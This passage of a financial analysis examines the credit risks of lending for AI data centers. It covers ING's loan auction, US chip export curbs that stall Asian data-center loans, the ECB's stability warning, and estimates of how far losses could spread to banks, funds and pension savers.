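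The contents of ING's auction support the explanation that the sale was routine, though anyone close to a seller has a reason to say so, because buyers offer less to a bank they think is desperate. If ING had mainly wanted to get rid of its Jupiter debt, it probably would not have offered 19 times as much debt from other projects. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) notes that banks often sell loans to free up capital or reduce their exposure to an industry.

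The fall in shares is also unlikely to have caused the auction, because ING was already asking for bids that day, only two days after the election, and a bank needs time to choose a dozen loans and prepare the documents. The fall could still have affected investors' bids. On the same day, bonds from CoreWeave and Galaxy Digital, a data center developer, led the losses in the junk bond market.

I think the banks would have sold some of these loans even without the election, because they had lent too much to one industry. The election gave them a reason to hurry. Jupiter's price was lower because of a problem with the project itself, not because of the election or the banks' heavy lending to the industry.

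### Zankore's $3.1 billion loan

One of the largest loans to stall in Asia was for Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that Nvidia, Nokia and the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison are developing together. Zankore had arranged in September to borrow up to $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia chips, and aimed to have 1 gigawatt of capacity within three years, according to *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* (Dina, 2026).

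Then, on 19 November, the United States began requiring companies to get a license to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, said that syndication of Zankore's loan had stalled and that Zankore had not yet drawn any money. Two unnamed people said lenders were asking whether Zankore could legally import the chips and use them in Indonesia, including to serve customers remotely. The lenders were also considering what would happen if the United States delayed, refused or later withdrew a license.

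These questions differ from the ones American lenders were asking about Google's guarantees, because a guarantee of repayment can't make a chip shipment legal. If Nvidia guaranteed Zankore's debt, lenders could seek repayment from Nvidia should the government withdraw the license after Zankore had bought the chips and Zankore could no longer pay. The guarantee would not help Zankore get the chips. Reuters did not report any such guarantee for this loan.

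The stall has probably cost the lenders little so far, because they have not paid out any money. They may require Zankore to get a license before it draws on the loan. Manoj Purush, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects lenders to use this condition more often. Two people told Reuters that lenders might cancel a signed but undrawn loan if a neocloud failed to get its license. A neocloud that had already reserved power and started building would still have to pay for both.

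The banks have a problem with unsold debt. Citigroup, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank underwrote the loan, according to Mayer Brown (2026), the law firm that advised them. If they split it equally, each promised up to $620 million, which is more than the face value of all 12 loans in ING's auction. ING was therefore trying to reduce its data center lending through the auction while it risked keeping more of this loan than it had planned.

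### Other Asian loans in doubt

The export rule also applies to data centers outside the five countries if they supply a lot of computing to a company based in China. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units by the formula in earlier American chip rules, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small number for a modern data center. Companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

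Lenders now have to know who uses the computers as well as where they are. If a data center outside the United States can't or won't disclose its owners, the rule treats the exporter as knowing of a prohibited use. Purush expects operators to start asking customers who will use the capacity and requiring them to report any change.

| Borrower | Amount sought | Customers | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
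| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance and others | Some delayed a decision to do more checks |
| Zankore, Indonesia | up to $3.1 billion | – | Syndication stalled |
| PaleBlueDot, for a site in South Korea | about $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Asked whether it needs a license |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance and others | Five discussed pulling out |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba and others | One bank declined to take part |
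| A data center in Thailand | $300 million | – | One fund withdrew |

The information on the Thai loan comes from 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026), which also describes the loans to Bridge, Aolani and Digital Halo. Faisal writes that Bloomberg found four troubled loans worth $7.8 billion in total. Bridge, Aolani and Digital Halo account for about $7.5 billion, so the Thai loan is probably the fourth. Both articles seem to draw on the same Bloomberg reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

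A borrower can still get its money when a bank refuses to join a loan. Other banks had already promised Digital Halo the full $372 million, so when one bank declined, they had more of the loan left to sell but still had to provide the money. A delay is more serious for Bridge, which was still seeking its $6.6 billion.

Citigroup and JPMorgan responded to the risk at Bridge by adding terms to the loan about American chip exports, Dina (2026) reported on 18 November in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*. According to Faisal, these terms make Bridge responsible for complying with the export rules and could let the lenders declare a default if it doesn't. The lenders could then demand early repayment, but Bridge might have just lost ByteDance's business and have less cash to repay them. The clause gives Bridge a strong reason to obey the rules, but it protects lenders less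 well than refusing to release money until Bridge has a license.

Other efforts to raise money and pass on risk also ran into trouble. The Singapore bank DBS had been arranging for investors to take on part of any losses on about $1 billion of loans, but progress slowed after the new rule. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, suspended its plan to list shares in the United States. Bankers in Singapore told Bloomberg that lending for chips in Southeast Asia could slow for six to twelve months.

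According to Faisal, none of these deals had been reported canceled by late November. The deals are poor evidence of how lenders reacted to the fall in technology shares, because the new rule is enough to explain the questions about licenses. Lenders would have had to ask them even if shares had risen. Nervousness about AI debt may have made some lenders quicker to withdraw, but that effect can't be measured from the reports.

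### Lending that continued

Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders had become more cautious in Asia but were not leaving the market. Data center borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region had raised $36.9 billion in 2026 by 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to the data provider Dealogic. But more than ten of those eleven months came before the export rule, so a sharp slowdown in the last two weeks might not show in the total.

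Natixis, one of Zankore's lenders, calculated that banks had made $48 billion of syndicated loans for data centers in Southeast Asia since 2023. Projects with Chinese owners and tenants accounted for $3.6 billion, or 7.5%. The loans at risk probably go well beyond this group. Bridge, for instance, serves ByteDance but is outside the group because it belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, and it was seeking almost twice the $3.6 billion.

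On 19 November, the day bids were due in ING's auction, Blue Owl was preparing to sell $513 million of mortgage-backed bonds in the United States. *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal* (Coen, 2026) reports that the money would help it buy a newly built data center in northern Virginia that Amazon had leased. The sale could still fail, but Blue Owl evidently thought it could find buyers two weeks after the market fall.

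Those buyers would take much less risk than Jupiter's lenders. The building already exists, so a missing construction permit can't stop it from opening, and Amazon has much stronger finances than Oracle. The bonds are also backed by a mortgage on the building, a protection that Hyperion's bondholders probably lack. The sale is small enough that a few large funds could buy all of it, while the banks behind Jupiter had to find buyers for a loan 35 times as large.

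## How far losses could spread

Selling the $800 million of loans that ING and Société Générale offered in November would have cost the two banks only $120 million, even at 85 cents on the dollar. The bigger danger is that many AI investments could lose value at the same time, because they depend on the same few companies for income.

### One customer behind three investments

Suppose a pension fund has invested $100 million in AI. It owns $40 million of a chipmaker's shares, $30 million of bonds on a data center that a hyperscaler leases, and $30 million of a private loan to a neocloud that supplies the same hyperscaler. The hyperscaler then announces that it will build much less next year, but keeps paying all its bills.

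The chipmaker will sell fewer chips, so its shares fall by, say, 20%. Bond investors start to doubt that the hyperscaler will renew its lease. Lenders worry that the neocloud will lose its main contract.

| Investment | Amount | What changes | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's shares | $40 million | Investors expect lower sales | $8.0 million |
| 20-year bonds paying 7% | $30 million | Buyers want 7.5% | $1.5 million |
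| Four-year loan paying 9% | $30 million | Lenders want 11% | $1.9 million |

The pension fund has lost $11.4 million, although no borrower has missed a payment. It will recover the $3.4 million lost on the bonds and the loan if it can hold them until they come due and the borrowers repay in full. The shares may never recover. The fall in the loan's value may take months to appear in the fund's accounts, because private loans rarely trade.

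Separate investments can depend closely on one company, such as Meta. At the end of October 2026, S&P kept Meta's AA- rating but changed its outlook from stable to negative, meaning it might downgrade the company within two years. S&P thought Meta had fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). S&P expected Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027.

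Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* that Meta's cash deficit would peak at $71 billion in 2027, and that leased data centers would help push its debt to 1.3 times yearly earnings by 2028, up from about 0.1 times in 2025. That is still less than a third of the peak S&P expected at Oracle. Meta had leased data centers partly to protect its credit rating, but S&P was counting the leases toward Meta's debt.

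S&P made the same change to its outlook for the special-purpose companies behind Hyperion and El Paso, Schmedders writes. S&P's view of Meta therefore affected almost $40 billion of bonds, even though the two campuses have different majority owners. Splitting an investment between the two bonds would reduce an investor's exposure to a construction delay in Louisiana, but not their exposure to Meta.

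The bonds' ratings follow Meta's, so the change does not mean that anything had gone wrong at either campus. If S&P cut Meta by one notch and kept the same gap between its rating and theirs, the bonds would fall from A+ to A, which is still well within investment grade.

S&P worried that Meta was spending too much, whereas the hyperscaler in the example suddenly spends less. A cut would leave Meta with more cash for its debts and less need to sell new bonds, which could raise the price of its existing ones. Shares in Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose on 4 November for a similar reason. Chipmakers and neoclouds would probably lose from a cut in any case. Holders of data center bonds would lose mainly if they took the cut as a sign that Meta needed less computing and might not renew its leases.

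### The European Central Bank's warning

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, published its half-yearly assessment of financial risks, the *Financial Stability Review* (2026), on 18 November. In the foreword, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes that AI companies' share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations while the companies take on more debt. He adds that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes the real demand for AI hard to measure.

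Trouble raising money or competition from cheaper AI models could disappoint investors, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). Losses could then spread from shares to bonds. The ECB does not think a fall in AI asset prices would directly cause material losses at euro area banks. It is more worried about the banks' links to other financial companies, such as investment funds and insurers, which have weaker protections.

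A private credit fund might raise $1 billion from pension funds, borrow $500 million from a bank and lend the whole $1.5 billion to AI companies. If the loans lose 20% of their value, the pension funds lose $300 million and the bank loses nothing. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than two-thirds of their value. But the bank might get nervous and refuse to renew its loan to the fund long before that, and the fund would then have to sell assets or stop lending.

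The largest figure in the ECB's warning is more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear as debt on big technology companies' balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). This total measures what the companies have promised to pay, which is very different from what lenders could lose. A hyperscaler's promise to pay rent makes its own bonds riskier but protects the lender that financed the building.

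Figures for the euro area are much smaller, and most of them cover more than AI.

| Euro area exposure | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds in the euro market | about €40 billion | August 2026 |
| Insurers' private credit, all industries | about €211 billion | May 2026 |
| Pension funds' private credit, all industries | €52 billion | May 2026 |

Arise News reported the first figure from an ECB blog post, and Parameter, a financial news site, reported the other two from the ECB's May review. If AI companies' share of private credit in the euro area matched the BIS estimate of nearly 8%, insurers would hold about €17 billion of loans to AI companies and pension funds about €4 billion. Both groups may hold more AI debt under other labels, such as property or infrastructure.

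In May the ECB also tested the effects of a severe shock involving private credit. The Asia Business Daily reported that pension funds would lose 5% to 6% of their total assets and insurers around 4%, while banks would lose at most 1.3% of their capital. Euro area pension funds have more than €3 trillion of assets, so a 5% loss would exceed €150 billion, about three times their private credit holdings. Most of their losses must therefore come from other assets. The test seems to measure a broad fall in markets, so its results are of little use for estimating how much damage AI loans could do by themselves.

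The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, was calmer about the bonds that hyperscalers sell in euros. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November, Lagarde (2026) wrote that investors had absorbed these bonds smoothly. She said the sales had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs but had only small, temporary effects on similar companies and no significant effect on governments. She expected AI borrowing to grow substantially and was unsure how that would affect the market.

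Lagarde was answering a question about whether hyperscalers were raising governments' borrowing costs. Investors can buy a bond without trouble and still lose money on it later, so her answer is compatible with the warning the ECB published twelve days afterward.

### Reviews of banks' data center loans

The ECB and the Bank of England have also begun reviewing how much banks have lent to data centers, according to Sing Tao Daily's summary of a Financial Times report. The summary includes no findings or details of what the two central banks are asking.

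The ECB's work on private credit gives some idea of what such a review can involve. The ECB has asked banks for detailed figures since 2024, and in March 2026 it stepped up inspections of how they manage risk and test hard-to-sell investments, according to The Portugal Post (2026).

For data centers, the central banks would need to know how much of each loan a bank had planned to sell but still holds. They would also need totals for each tenant and guarantor.

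Some banks may have paid outside investors to share their losses, as JPMorgan and SMBC were considering in the spring. The ECB's November review includes a separate analysis of how much banks rely on such investors. If the investors put up their money in advance, an AI slump does not cancel the protection. But the bank may not find anyone willing to provide new protection when it expires.

### What a $14 trillion fall in shares would do to lenders

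Stefan Hepp, an adjunct assistant professor at the University of Chicago's business school, has tried to estimate losses across the whole system. In the Chicago Booth article, he describes first sorting AI debt into several kinds.

| Kind of debt | Amount | Main holders or lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | $520 billion | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds |
| Project and data center loans | $250 billion | Banks and others |
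| Private credit | $200 billion | Private credit funds |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed bonds | $60 billion | Insurers, pension funds and others |
| Loans secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion | Private credit funds and others |

The rows add up to almost $1.1 trillion, though some debt could belong in more than one. The figure for private credit is Hepp's own estimate. He leaves out guarantees and loans from suppliers such as Nvidia because he could not measure them reliably.

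Hepp then assumed a severe fall in AI shares, of $10 trillion to $14 trillion, and worked out which debts would come under pressure. Loans secured on shares would be first, because lenders can demand more security as soon as the shares fall. Loans secured on chips would come under pressure when lenders lower their estimates of the chips' resale value. A project loan may be safe until the project's tenant weakens financially, the borrower breaks a condition of the loan, or the loan needs refinancing.

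Hepp estimated that lenders would permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion, roughly 1% of what shareholders would lose in his scenario. According to Schmedders, companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November. That is 30% to 42% of the fall Hepp assumed, although the two figures may cover different companies. Lenders had marked down some debt by then, but no large AI borrower was reported to have defaulted. This supports Hepp's view that shareholders can lose a great deal without lenders losing much, at least over a few months.

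The estimate depends heavily on whether the hyperscalers' bonds default. Hepp expects the strongest companies' bonds to fall in price but not to default. If none of the hyperscalers' bonds default, the other $545 billion of debt would take all the permanent losses and lose 11% to 26% of its value.

Oracle is the obvious weak point. If it defaulted on its $129.5 billion of debt and creditors recovered 40%, they would lose about $78 billion, more than Hepp's low estimate of losses on all AI lending. Lenders to the campuses that Oracle rents would also lose money.

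The result will also go out of date as companies borrow more. Goldman forecasts $545 billion of AI project finance for 2027, which happens to equal the existing debt outside the hyperscalers' bonds. If companies borrowed that much and repaid little of what they already owe, that debt would double in a year, and the same percentage losses would cost lenders $120 billion to $280 billion.

Hepp found that private credit funds and specialized AI lending funds would suffer the first losses, which would fall mostly on the pension plans and endowments invested in those funds. Insurers owned by private equity firms would also lose money. This conclusion depends on his assumption that banks rarely hold the riskiest parts of the debt.

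Banks may be carrying more risk than they planned on construction loans they haven't sold, because they may have expected to pass on much of it by now. A 30% loss on the $56 billion of loans for the three Oracle campuses would come to nearly $17 billion, and banks would bear most of it if they still held the loans. But groups of several dozen banks made those loans together, so the average bank would lose hundreds of millions of dollars, though the lead banks could lose much more.

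Hepp expects losses to emerge slowly. Many of these lenders do not depend on short-term borrowing, so they can wait, renegotiate a loan in private and reduce its recorded value over several quarters. This makes a panic less likely, but it also means a pension fund may not know for a year or more how much it has lost.

### How a slump could become a credit crisis

Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, argued in December 2026 that if a few technology giants reduced their spending, investors would mark down shares, bonds and private loans at the same time. Lenders would then become less willing to fund new projects or refinance old ones. That could turn a slowdown in AI investment into a serious downturn, even if the giants kept paying everything they owed.

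A fall in prices can turn into a real loss when a loan has to be refinanced. If no lender will replace a construction loan when it falls due, the developer can default even if the building earns enough to cover the interest.

A halt in lending could do more damage than Hepp's loss estimates suggest. If lenders supplied only half of the almost $1 trillion that Goldman's forecasts implied for 2027, the companies would have to find nearly $500 billion elsewhere or build less. That shortfall is more than three times Hepp's highest estimate of credit losses, and much of the cost would fall on chipmakers, builders and their workers.

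Events in November fit the middle of this argument better than its beginning, because prices fell and some lenders pulled back although the hyperscalers had not cut their spending plans. Lenders still distinguished between borrowers. While Jupiter's lenders faced a price of 85 cents on the dollar, Blue Owl was preparing to sell bonds backed by a finished building that Amazon had leased.

Schmedders also points out that AI debt has reached ordinary savers. In August the Fidelity Convertible Securities Fund, a mutual fund, held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million, or 1.6% of its portfolio. If those bonds lost half their value, the fund would lose only 0.8%. So the debt has spread widely, but spreading it can keep each investor's loss small.

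### Reasons to expect less damage

The best counterargument to Schmedders is that most hyperscalers can afford their debts. Hepp considers their borrowing manageable by the usual measures, and S&P's forecast for Meta supports this, but the counterargument is much weaker for Oracle.

Banks also hold only part of the debt, and usually the part that borrowers must repay first. The ECB found in its review that euro area banks were in a strong position to absorb shocks. It said in a report quoted by the Catalan newspaper Ara that private credit funds had borrowed relatively little and that most of their money was long-term, unlike the money behind subprime mortgages (risky American home loans whose losses helped cause the 2008 crisis). Euro area banks were also much less exposed to private credit than they had once been to subprime.

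That makes a repeat of 2008 unlikely, but the protection has limits. Several American private credit funds began restricting withdrawals in early 2026 after borrowers defaulted, Parameter reported. A restriction spares the fund from selling its loans at low prices, but an investor who needs cash has to sell something else. Banks can also lose money even when they are senior lenders. Some big banks suffered large losses when three companies heavily involved in asset-backed loans collapsed, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The companies were First Brands and Tricolor in the United States and Market Financial Solutions in Britain.

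Loan prices are also somewhat reassuring. The Wisconsin and Texas loans were still priced above 90 cents on the dollar in November, which is too high for buyers to be expecting heavy losses. But a price in the low 90s would be a sign of trouble. Most of the debt has no public price, and the loans banks choose to sell may be better or worse than the ones they keep.

### The figures that are missing

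Nobody can reliably total AI debt because investors report it under different categories. For example, a lender to a special-purpose company like the one behind Hyperion might record the debt as private credit, infrastructure or property. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes this structure as common.

Adding up what each investor reports can also count the same debt twice. If a private credit fund lends $100 million to a data center, using $60 million from an insurer and $40 million from a bank, the three will report $200 million of exposure between them, even though they can't lose more than $100 million in total. The sum will be too low if it leaves out a chipmaker's guarantee, since the chipmaker may have to pay.

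| Who has the information | What outsiders often can't see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit funds | Which tenants' payments their loans depend on, and how much the funds have borrowed | Totals for each tenant and guarantor, and the funds' own debts |
| Insurers | AI debt held under different labels or through related companies | One total for each tenant across all investments |
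| Special-purpose companies | Tenants' rights to leave, limits on guarantees, and cash available for debt payments | Yearly accounts and a summary of the main contracts |
| Banks | Unsold construction loans, and loans to funds that lend to AI companies | Data center lending reported separately from other property |
| Chipmakers and other guarantors | When they would have to pay, and to whom | A list of guarantees with amounts and conditions |

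Some of this would be easy to publish. JPMorgan, for example, could separate data centers from the other buildings in its $29 billion property category. Contract terms are harder to publish, because a hyperscaler does not want its competitors to know what rent it pays or when it can leave. A summary could omit the rent and still give when the tenant can leave and the most it would owe.

In May the ECB called for better data collection, more sharing of existing data within the European Union and consistent definitions. Consistent definitions would help most with double counting. If a regulator knew which fund, bank and insurer had financed the same data center, it could trace the $100 million in the example through all three.

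In *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, Gomes (2026), a finance professor at the Wharton School, argues that the United States has a similar problem. He writes that the Federal Reserve has studied banks and mortgages closely since 2008 but needs to learn much more about private markets, including who would bear AI losses, how much those investors have borrowed and when their debts fall due. He also warns that raising interest rates could expose weaknesses the Federal Reserve does not yet understand.

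Regulators could collect these figures confidentially, but private investors would still have to obtain their own. Hepp advises investors in private funds to ask which companies' payments they ultimately depend on, and he wants insurers to look across all their related portfolios. A pension fund has the most power to insist on answers before it commits money, since afterward it may be unable to withdraw for years.
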